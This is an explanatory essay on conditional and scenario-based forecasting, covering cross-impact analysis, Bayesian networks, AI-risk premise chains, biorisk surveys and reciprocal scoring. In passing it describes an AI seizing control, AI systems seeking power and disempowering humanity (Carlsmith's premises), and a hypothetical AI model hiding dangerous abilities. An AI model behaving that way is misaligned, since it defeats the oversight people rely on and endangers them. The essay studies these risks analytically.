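Experts also get tired, because they have to answer a question about each ordered pair of events. Ten events have 90 such pairs, and forty have 1,560. Gordon warns that the "chances for falling asleep before completion are high".

Half of the questions are unnecessary if the answers are probabilities, not causal effects. Once a forecaster has said that B has a 45% chance if A happens, the chance of A if B happens follows from that answer and the starting probabilities of A and B. Ten events then need ten starting probabilities and 45 answers about pairs. But describing all 1,024 combinations of ten events takes 1,023 numbers, because the probabilities of the combinations add up to 100%. Many sets of 1,023 numbers would fit the same 55 answers.

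Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) build on this in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*. They ask how many times more likely one event becomes if another is known to happen:

C = P(A|B) / P(A) = P(B|A) / P(B)

This multiplier is the same in both directions. In the licence example, 0.75/0.5 and 0.45/0.3 both equal 1.5. Nobody can give the contradictory answers about plastics, because there is only one question to answer. The multiplier's upper limit is 1 divided by the larger of the two probabilities, which here is 1/0.5 = 2.

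Experts can give a range instead of a single multiplier. Before each new answer, software calculates which values are still compatible with the earlier ones, which prevents contradictions. After the last answer, it searches for the highest and lowest risk among all the joint probabilities that fit the answers. The gap between the two shows how much the experts' answers leave undecided.

Salo and colleagues illustrate it with a nuclear waste site in Belgium. Nine factors, such as earthquakes and the condition of the barriers, combine into 1,152 scenarios. The analysis bounds the probability that people receive more than a set dose of radiation. With only a range of probabilities for each factor's outcomes, the upper bound was 57.6%. Adding the links that experts saw between factors lowered it only to 57.1%. Also assuming that six of the factors were almost independent lowered it to 42.7%.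 These figures don't measure the real site's safety, but they show that an expert who is confident that two factors are unrelated may be more useful than one who can describe a link between them.

### Fitting one set of probabilities to messy answers

Workshop participants may not have the patience to check every answer. The method in Roponen and Salo's *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (2023) accepts contradictory answers and finds the probabilities that fit them as closely as possible. For each pair of outcomes, it compares the joint probability implied by the experts' numbers with the fitted joint probability. It minimises the sum of the squared differences while keeping the starting probabilities fixed.

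The researchers tried it with experts on 3D printing, to help the Finnish Defence Forces plan for 2035. The 11 factors had three possible outcomes each, which gave 177,147 scenarios. In a four-hour online workshop, the experts refined the factors, agreed how likely each outcome was, and then rated the links between outcomes from −3 to 3. The researchers converted these ratings into multipliers from 1/3 to 3. Some ratings were impossible. For example, the experts rated steady growth of the industry as making at least one outcome for printing costs more likely and none less likely, which cannot happen because the probabilities of those outcomes must add up to 100%.

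The experts gave a 70% chance that 3D printing would have little importance for the army's spare parts in peacetime, and a 45% chance that it would have little importance in a crisis. Those numbers alone allow the chance of both to be anywhere from 15% to 45%, and it would be 31.5% if the two outcomes were independent. The fitted probabilities put it at 41%, so the links between the outcomes raised it above the independent figure. The result reflects a belief that if 3D printing has little importance in a crisis, it will nearly always have little importance in peacetime too.

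The program fits the factors one at a time because fitting them all at once used too much memory. Earlier factors have more influence on the result, so the researchers started with the global industry, moved on to Finland and finished with the army. The answer is not unique, because the 11 factors have only 55 pairs, far too few to determine 177,147 probabilities. Where the experts gave no information, the program chooses probabilities that are fairly close to equal across scenarios.

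It also can't identify which of two conflicting answers is wrong. Given the forecaster's numbers for the three companies, it would keep each at 50% and allow futures in which two of them are first. She would instead want to lower the 50% and keep the rule that only one can be first. Gordon likewise said of the original method that only the participants can decide which judgment to change.

### Bayesian networks

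Another way to reduce the number of questions is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each event to those it affects directly, and no loops. Each event has a table with its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. The probability of a complete future is the product of one number from each table. If no event in a set of ten has more than two arrows pointing to it, 35 numbers are enough to calculate the probabilities of all 1,024 futures.

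Leaving out arrows reduces the number of probabilities the forecaster has to estimate. Suppose she thinks that AI doing most of a company's research affects licensing only by making a serious accident more likely. She draws one arrow from the research to the accident and one from the accident to the licence, but none directly from the research to the licence. She gives a 50% chance that AI does most of the research. She puts the chance of an accident at 30% if it does and 10% if it doesn't, and the chance of a licence at 70% after an accident and 20% without one.

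An accident then has a 20% chance overall, and the chance of a licence is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 30%, as before. But if AI does most of the research, the chance of a licence is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 35%. If she still believes the 45% she gave earlier, her diagram is missing a path from AI research to licensing. Perhaps governments would act on the news about AI research itself, before any accident, and she should add an arrow for that. Two forecasters may also disagree because one includes an arrow that the other omits.

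Researchers have drawn diagrams of this kind for AI risk, but mostly without numbers. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) maps how an AI far more intelligent than people could seize control, and which precautions could prevent it. It uses fault trees, which show which failures would have to combine to cause a disaster, and influence diagrams, which are similar to Bayesian networks but include decisions. It leaves the probabilities for others to supply. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) made a causal map of milestones on the way to transformative AI, and identified memory and an AI system's internal representations among the likely warning signs. Such a map can help readers decide what to watch, but not how much to worry when one of the signs appears.

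Adding numbers to a causal diagram is hard because experts can disagree about the arrows as well as the probabilities. For example, they may disagree about whether a serious accident would lead to regulation. The conditional trees described earlier avoid this problem because they only require experts to say how a sign would change their beliefs, without explaining why.

### Consistency without probabilities

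Cross-impact balance, which dates from 2001, does not use probabilities. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) presents it as a way to avoid the practical difficulties of older versions. Experts choose a few factors, give each some possible states, and rate how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of the other factors, usually from −3 to 3. To test a scenario, an analyst adds up the ratings that each factor's possible states receive from the states of the other factors in that scenario. The scenario is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state.

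Take two factors, AI progress (fast or slow) and regulation (strict or light). Suppose fast progress promotes strict rules and slow progress promotes light ones, while strict rules promote slow progress and light rules promote fast progress. None of the four scenarios is consistent. Fast progress with light rules leads to strict rules, which lead to slow progress, which leads to light rules, which lead back to fast progress. The ratings describe a reasonable view of the world, in which governments react late and the situation keeps changing, but a search for a stable scenario would find none.

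The usual software can follow such a cycle. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), which uses cross-impact balance for scenarios from 2025 to 2050, describes how repeated updating ends in either a fixed scenario or a small cycle.

Salo and colleagues object that the test is far too strict for judging risk. In a published example with five factors, only three of 324 scenarios passed, and an analyst who studied only those three could badly underestimate the danger from the other 321. Scenarios that fail are not necessarily unlikely, and the test doesn't assign probabilities to those that pass. The ratings also have no fixed meaning, since one expert's 2 may be another's 3. Cross-impact balance is useful for choosing a few scenarios to write up, but the forecaster still has to estimate how likely they are.

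### Uses on AI and the missing tests

Cross-impact analysis has a small role in work on AI risk. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other industries, encourages AI companies to use it before important decisions, such as releasing a new model, and to ask for probabilities instead of ratings. For example, a company could ask how a release would change the chance that each competitor releases its own model earlier. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists it among measures for general-purpose AI.

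The 2023 review describes one application, by Kilian and colleagues (2023), that covered the development of AI worldwide. It produced four groups of futures:

- slow progress, with AI spreading widely while countries turn inwards;
- moderate progress, with power moving from governments to leading AI companies;
- moderate progress, with many limited systems in different parts of the economy;
- fast progress, concentrated in one place and starting in a non-Western country.

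Kilian and colleagues found that the risks differ between groups. A planner could use the groups to check that a policy does not depend on one kind of future, but the review reports no probabilities for them.

The review also warns that simulations concentrate on likely futures and may miss catastrophes. It found theoretical arguments that the method is accurate, but no empirical studies. Gordon conceded in 1994 that nobody had proved the method's central assumption that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than unconditional ones. The 1968 program's first trials included a historical case, the American decision to deploy Minuteman missiles. Gordon and Hayward supplied the estimates themselves and already knew the outcome, so the plausible results are not evidence that the method is accurate.

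There is one good reason to expect some benefit from making probabilities coherent. Suppose the forecaster reduces her 50% for each of the three companies to 33%. If one of them is first, the sum of her three squared errors falls from 0.75 to about 0.67. If none of them is, it falls from 0.75 to 0.33. Her forecasts improve whatever happens, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that incoherent probabilities can always be improved in this way under the Brier score. But only the right correction guarantees an improvement, and the 1968 program's random draws don't produce that correction. The gain can also be tiny compared with the errors that remain, and a forecaster whose probabilities are already coherent gains nothing, even if she is badly wrong about all three companies.

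Cross-impact analysis lacks tests partly because few people use it. Millett (2014) notes in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that very few scenario analysts have used either cross-impact analysis or probabilities, and that Shell's first scenario planners firmly rejected probabilities. Panula-Ontto (2016), who designed a new version in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, says the methods are little known and rarely used, perhaps because good software is scarce and the instructions are hard to follow.

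Some old cross-impact studies can now be checked against what happened. Gordon mentions one for the Paris airport authority on air traffic from 1974 to 1990, and another on the European car industry up to 2000. Salo and colleagues suggest returning to such studies to compare the multipliers that experts gave with how often the events happened together. A few dozen linked events from a single industry would give only a weak test.

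A forecasting tournament could give a quicker answer. Organisers could choose clearly linked questions that close within a year and randomly assign forecasters to answer them directly or to work through the links first. If the second group's Brier scores were no better, the extra hours of questions would be hard to justify as a way to improve accuracy, though the exercise might still expose contradictions and help people understand why they disagree.

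## Asking what would follow if a scenario came true

A planner with a handful of whole scenarios, instead of a long list of linked events, can skip most of the questions about pairs. She asks forecasters how likely each scenario is, then how likely the outcome would be if that scenario came true. Multiplying the two for each scenario and adding up the results gives the overall probability. This is the formula for P(U) from the first section, with more than two branches:

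P(U) = P(s₁)P(U|s₁) + P(s₂)P(U|s₂) + P(s₃)P(U|s₃) + …

Suppose U is a disaster that kills at least a million people by 2050, and the scenarios are slow, moderate and fast progress in AI. The figures are invented. The last two columns show what happens if a forecaster moves ten points of probability from slow progress to fast.

| Scenario | Probability | Risk of disaster | Adds to total | New probability | Adds to total |
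|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 1% | 0.3 points | 20% | 0.2 points |
| Moderate | 50% | 3% | 1.5 points | 50% | 1.5 points |
| Fast | 20% | 15% | 3.0 points | 30% | 4.5 points |
| Total | 100% | | 4.8% | 100% | 6.2% |

The total rises from 4.8% to 6.2%, although the forecaster has not changed her mind about how dangerous any scenario would be. The fast scenario is the least likely of the three, but it accounts for most of the risk, so it deserves most of her time. Halving its 15% probability would take 1.5 points off the original total, while doubling the risk under slow progress would add only 0.3 points.

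Two forecasters can also agree on the total for different reasons. A second forecaster might give the scenarios 20%, 40% and 40%, put the risk under fast progress at 8.5%, and also get a total of 4.8%. If progress turns out to be fast, the first forecaster's estimate will rise to 15% and the second's to 8.5%, a difference nobody would have expected from their totals alone.

The sum works only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possible future. Most published sets therefore need a "none of these" entry, and it is hard to estimate the risk in a future that nobody has described. LEAP's best-match question has a similar problem, because "slow" also covers a world in which AI stops improving next year, and forecasters have to include that world in their average.

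### What economists expect from rapid progress

Karger and colleagues used this design, with the three scenarios from LEAP, to forecast the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of the experts they invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and less cited than those who didn't. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the results.

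On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% probability, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. They forecast each quantity without any assumption about AI, then again assuming each scenario for 2030. The table shows their median forecasts.

| | Around 2025 | 2050, no assumption | 2050, after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in GDP | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth in productivity | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
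| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

The economists also expected that rapid progress would raise the share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households from 71% in 2023 to 80% by 2050. These changes would be large, but all have precedents. The American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973.

Economists give moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61% but still forecast growth close to its recent rate. They explained that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and power would offset some of the gains. If their overall forecast of 2.5% is a probability-weighted average and rapid progress means 3.5% growth, the other scenarios must average about 2.3%. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would then lift the overall forecast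 only to 2.9%.

That calculation treats medians as if they were averages, but the formula is exact only for averages and probabilities. Someone who sees a 90% chance of 2% growth and a 10% chance of 20% growth has a median of 2% and an average of 3.8%. A median near the trend can therefore hide a substantial probability of explosive growth. For 2050 under rapid progress, the median economist gave a growth range of 1% to 7%.

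The groups differed more when they assumed rapid progress. The median AI specialist expected growth of 5.3% in 2050, and the median superforecaster expected 4.0%. Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run concerned how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how fast AI would improve. This goes against a common view that economists agree about the effects and differ only on whether such AI will arrive. But the scenarios stop in 2030, while the forecasts run to 2050. Two people who assume the same AI in 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and the analysis would count that as a disagreement about economics.

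### A condition that had already come true

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The researchers also asked what the risk would be in 2028 if AI gained various abilities by early 2026. If AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert thought the yearly risk would be 1.5%.

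Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

An expert whose forecasts matched both medians must have thought the condition at most 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% accounts for all of the 0.3%. Once she learned that AI had passed the test early, her estimate should have risen to 1.5%, and still quoting 0.3% would understate her view by a factor of five. She could reasonably stay below 1.5% if she decided that a test AI passed so easily must measure less than she had thought, but people can use the same reasoning to dismiss any warning sign after it appears.

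The researchers asked about safeguards in the same way. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That forecast fell to 0.4% if, in addition, companies kept their most capable models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving forbidden help), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By these forecasts, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

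### Long chains of premises

Forecasters can also multiply a series of conditional probabilities. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The product was about 5%. In 2023, Good Judgment had superforecasters review the argument and give their own probabilities, which Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table also gives the running product, the probability that every premise so far is true.

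| Premise | Carlsmith | Running product | Superforecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands strategy and outdoes the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that do | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
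| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This leads to humanity permanently losing power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The chain of premises helps locate where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree. The superforecasters thought the first three premises were twice as likely to all be true as Carlsmith did. They disagreed with him about what would happen next, because they expected people to prevent or contain the damage. The last premise also lowered their overall probability a lot, but Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics, on which a forecasting record counts for less.

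The main objection to such arguments is that they commit what the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any premise 95% or more, so each extra premise lowers the product. They also tend to forget to assume the earlier premises when they estimate a later one. Suppose six premises all depend on whether alignment is hard or easy, which are equally likely. Each premise has a 95% chance if alignment is hard and a 50% chance if it is easy. Taken alone, each has a 72.5% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 15%. The true probability of all six is 38%, the average of 74% in the hard case and 2% in the easy one. Someone who has granted the first five premises should be almost sure that alignment is hard and give the sixth about 93%.

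The writer also chooses how many premises to include. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reorganises Carlsmith's argument and includes a claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training. A forecaster who added this claim to the chain at 80% would cut her product by a fifth, but if the other premises already imply it, adding it should leave the product unchanged.

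Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, accepts that his estimate may depend on how many premises he uses. He notes that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false, so the product of their conditional probabilities is a lower bound on the risk. By then he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He defends giving numbers because they convey his view better than a phrase such as "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive.

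The superforecasters' answers partly test the objection. Their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%, five times the product in the table. The fallacy would produce such a gap, but so can multiplying medians. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. Both medians are 10%, so their product is 1%, but two of the three people think the pair is 9% likely.

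Judging the whole story at once is also biased, since people tend to find detailed stories too believable. A forecaster can estimate the outcome's probability both directly and by multiplying the probabilities of the premises, each conditional on the earlier ones, then investigate any gap. If the product is far below her direct estimate, she can check whether she judged each premise as if all the earlier ones had come true.

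### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

Karger and colleagues estimated that AI would cause roughly half of the fall in labour force participation after rapid progress, or about 10 million jobs. They subtracted the 2.8-point fall under slow progress from the 7-point fall under rapid progress and attributed the remaining 4.2 points to AI. They warn in a footnote that the two worlds probably differ in other ways too, so the gap is not purely an effect of AI. For example, rapid progress might be more likely in a world with cheap energy and open trade, which would also affect jobs directly.

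The problem is worse for policy, because governments often act when they see danger coming. Suppose the warning sign is the discovery that an AI model has been hiding dangerous abilities, which has a 20% chance. Governments pass an emergency licensing law 90% of the time if it happens and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The harm is a deadly accident, and the law always halves its probability. (The figures are invented.)

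| | Probability | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Warning sign and law | 18% | 10% |
| Warning sign, no law | 2% | 20% |
| No warning sign, law | 8% | 1% |
| Neither | 72% | 2% |

The law passes in 26% of futures. An accident follows in 7.2% of those, but happens in only 2.5% of the futures without the law. An accident is therefore nearly three times as likely if the law passes, but a minister would be wrong to conclude that the law is dangerous. The probability of an accident would be 2.8% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%) if governments always passed the law and 5.6% if they never did.

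Statisticians write the first kind of number as P(U|c) and the second as P(U|do(c)), where "do" means that someone makes c happen regardless of what would normally lead to it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the mathematics for converting between them, which Jackson and colleagues give as a reason to model AI risks with Bayesian networks. Someone who reads that the law has passed should use 7.2%. An official deciding whether to pass it needs to compare 2.8% with 5.6%.

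The remedy in this example is to ask about the sign and the law together, as the table does, and compare futures that differ only in the law. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports researchers making this point about a similar question. Democrats might win an election because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after their win is weak evidence about the effect of their policies. Adding the earlier state of the economy as another condition helps, but each extra condition at least doubles the number of branches, and a common cause nobody thought of would still distort the answer.

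Sometimes the hidden cause is what the decision-maker knows. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines betting on Tesla's share price if its board fires Elon Musk. Firing him might help the company slightly, but it might also reveal that the chair hates him enough to damage Tesla in other ways. Bets on the price after a firing would then be low even if the firing itself helped. Asking only about prices long after the decision rules out a falling price as the cause of the firing, but the chair's motives could still affect both the firing and the later price.

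Dynomight criticises futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let conditional betting markets guide decisions. Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the organiser promises to follow the market, which would keep private motives from affecting the choice. In the counterexample, people bet on whether each of two coins will land heads. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. A trader is sure that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. She thinks coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. She should pay more for B, even though she thinks it is slightly less likely to land heads. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and she will win. If they discover the opposite, its price will fall and she will get her money back.

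In the comments, Hanson replied that the bets and the decision should use the same kind of conditional, but he didn't say which kind. Dynomight still favours more of these markets but would treat their prices like any other observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to weigh sceptically.

### How accurate conditional forecasts are

Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) explains how the site scores conditional pairs like those on the warning signs for extinction. In its example, forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the branch that occurs. If Bing misses 5%, only the 44% gets a score, so nobody can check the 12-point difference, which is the interesting part. Metaculus ran a contest for such questions,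 the *Conditional Cup* (2023), until the end of 2024, but its announcements give no accuracy results for conditional forecasts.

A large collection of pairs could still show whether people are calibrated on the branches that occur. It would provide the least evidence about unlikely conditions, which are often the ones that matter in scenario work. A hundred pairs whose condition has a 5% chance would produce about five scored forecasts. Forecasters also have little reason to be careful with these forecasts. An error of 30 percentage points adds 0.09 to the Brier score on average, but if the branch has only a 5% chance of being scored, the expected penalty is 0.0045.

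Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict, because people act on them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that if people always react to a forecast in a way that falsifies it, no single forecast can be correct. A conditional forecast can avoid this problem by giving one answer for each possible reaction. But only one reaction will happen, and the forecast itself may influence which one. The answer for that reaction could be right while the others are badly wrong, and nobody would be able to tell.

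Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens both with and without the change.

A randomised trial also shows both branches, since one group gets the treatment and the other doesn't. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the share of each group that would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

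| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. But a success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 people. The superforecasters came closest, mostly because they expected novices to struggle, though they also thought AI would double the success rate.

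This survey also gives a rough test of the 2025 biorisk study. The median expert in that study put the yearly risk at 1.5% if AI met a certain condition, which it had done by the time of this survey. Yet the new panel's median for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline, even though its question also counted outbreaks that do $1 trillion of damage. If the new forecasters had reacted as the earlier experts said they would, their estimate should have been several times higher. However, the panels were different, and some forecasters may not have known about the virology result.

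After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if, in a future trial, 25% of the novices with AI succeeded and 5% of the others did. The median answer was 0.7%. Repeating the trial with newer models could test whether people revise their estimates as much as they predicted.

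## Small probabilities, distant dates and combining the answers

The laboratory trial lowered the median forecast of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Changing the format of a question can change estimates of a small probability much more. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humans are to go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. It then showed people from the same sample ten reference probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in a lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. When it asked them to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance" of extinction, the median answer was 1 in 15 million.

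The first answer is 750,000 times the second. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. By comparison, the experts and superforecasters in the XPT differed by a factor of about eight on AI extinction.

Neither format is a reliable guide to what people believed. Many people use percentages loosely. Ezra Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. The "1 in X" answers can instead be too low. When the institute removed the rarest events from its list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely.

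The institute also changed the format and the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more. An employee expected a weaker effect on experts, who had already thought through their views, and on superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would lower the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction to about 1 in 200,000.

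### Formats for rare events

Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explain that people usually ignore very unlikely events but give them too much weight once asked about them. To correct this, they propose using comparison events. A forecaster says whether extinction is more or less likely than death by lightning, then does the same for other events until she has narrowed the range. Ranking all the events before giving any numbers serves the same purpose and also exposes contradictions between her ranking and her numbers.

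Karger tried this on Rodriguez during their interview. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the lightning figure, she said 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's answer of 1 in 50,000. But Karger hadn't made clear whether he meant the risk over a year or a lifetime. A lifetime risk of 1 in 50,000 is roughly 1 in 4 million a year, so her first guess was right for a single year. Comparison events help only if they cover the same period as the question.

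Stan Pinsent, commenting on the institute's plans, suggested asking forecasters first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact number. This doesn't require them to know the odds of being struck by lightning. He also wanted forecasters to see what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives a 1% chance of extinction from any biological cause and a 0.8% chance of extinction from natural pandemics is implying that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk, and may want to reconsider.

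Another commenter proposed asking about a series of death tolls. The XPT defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, or the death of 99.99994% of humanity. Some forecasters may have been picturing 99% of people dying. Asking separately about 90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on would make them notice the difference.

Trees can also help, since a forecaster who breaks a 1 in 10,000 event into steps may never have to judge a number below 1%. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend them for this reason. But people can judge an outcome less likely after seeing the small probability of each path that leads to it, which psychologists call the Unlikelihood Effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small group of people who gave extremely low answers.

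For a quantity such as a death toll, organisers can fix the probabilities and ask for the values. For example, they can ask which toll has a 1% chance of being exceeded, rather than how likely a toll above a million is. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats by having each participant answer some of the same questions both ways, in the first and last of five surveys.

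Few tests show which format is most accurate for rare events. In September 2024, Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on events whose true frequencies researchers know. Some formats had produced more accurate answers among the first few hundred participants, but Karger warned that this might not hold up. No format has since become standard. The safest course is to ask a random half of the panel for percentages and the other half for answers in "1 in X" form. If the two halves' answers differ a hundredfold, neither should be used in a cost-benefit calculation.

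### Paying people before the answer arrives

Even a well-chosen format won't help if forecasters don't try hard, and the promise of $10 in 2100 gives them little reason to research a question carefully. For questions that close soon, organisers can pay forecasters according to a proper score, but most competitions give prizes to the top-ranked forecasters. Witkowski (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, points out that such prizes don't reward honesty. Suppose ten people believe an event is 70% likely and say so. An eleventh who agrees will split the prize with the other ten if she also says 70%. If she says 100%, she has a 70% chance of winning it alone.

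For questions that won't close for decades, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying people for predicting each other:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Let each team research and discuss the question.
3. Have each person submit a forecast.
4. Pay each person more the closer the forecast is to the other team's median, using the squared difference.

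The scheme uses the median so that a few extreme answers cannot distort the target. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as they have collected the forecasts.

The plan depends on forecasters expecting each other to look for the truth. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and expect serious work to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do it too if they want to win.

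Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. Her best forecast is

f = (a × her estimate of the truth + b × her estimate of the others' average) / (a + b)

where a is how much she cares about the truth and b is the size of the prize. If everyone's evidence is unbiased, her own evidence is her best guide to both quantities, so she reports her honest estimate. A bigger prize makes it worth her while to gather better evidence.

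They discuss four ways this could fail. A forecaster might think the other team is biased and copy the bias, which is less tempting if its members are known to be well calibrated. She might leave out something only she knows. With 50 people on the other team, each with an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, but whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. People could be lazy, so organisers should require visible contributions to the discussion. Friends on opposite teams could collude, so membership should be secret.

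### Two tests

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One competed for prizes for accuracy, another for predicting what superforecasters would say, and the third could win prizes only by lottery. The errors in the table are in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower numbers are better.

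| Group | Median error, best guess | Median error, whole range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Prizes for predicting superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

For people's best guesses, prizes for predicting superforecasters' forecasts worked as well as prizes for predicting the outcome. For their full range of estimates, they worked slightly less well. Both kinds of prize worked better than the lottery, which is good evidence that the scheme makes people try harder. But the questions closed within four weeks, and the participants were predicting a panel more accurate than themselves, not another team like their own.

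The second test, in the summer of 2020, did use two teams, each with about a dozen excellent forecasters. They predicted American deaths from COVID-19 with no change in policy and under 13 alternatives, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The questions assumed that each policy was imposed immediately, with everything else held equal, which avoids the problem of governments acting because things are already bad. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83.

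Both teams also underestimated the deaths. Their combined median for 2020 was about 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, their median was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. If a forecaster had correctly predicted 379,000 deaths for 2020 and been scored against a median of 280,000 from the other team, her squared error would have been about 25 times that of someone who predicted 300,000.

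Most participants apparently didn't try to gain by misreporting their beliefs. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their forecasts had differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The COVID forecasts illustrate the main objection to reciprocal scoring, that it rewards shared error. The model above assumes that forecasters' mistakes are independent and cancel out. If everyone's evidence leads to an estimate that is 30% too low, everyone reports that estimate and collects the prize. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, so a scheme that paid them for matching each other would not have corrected them.

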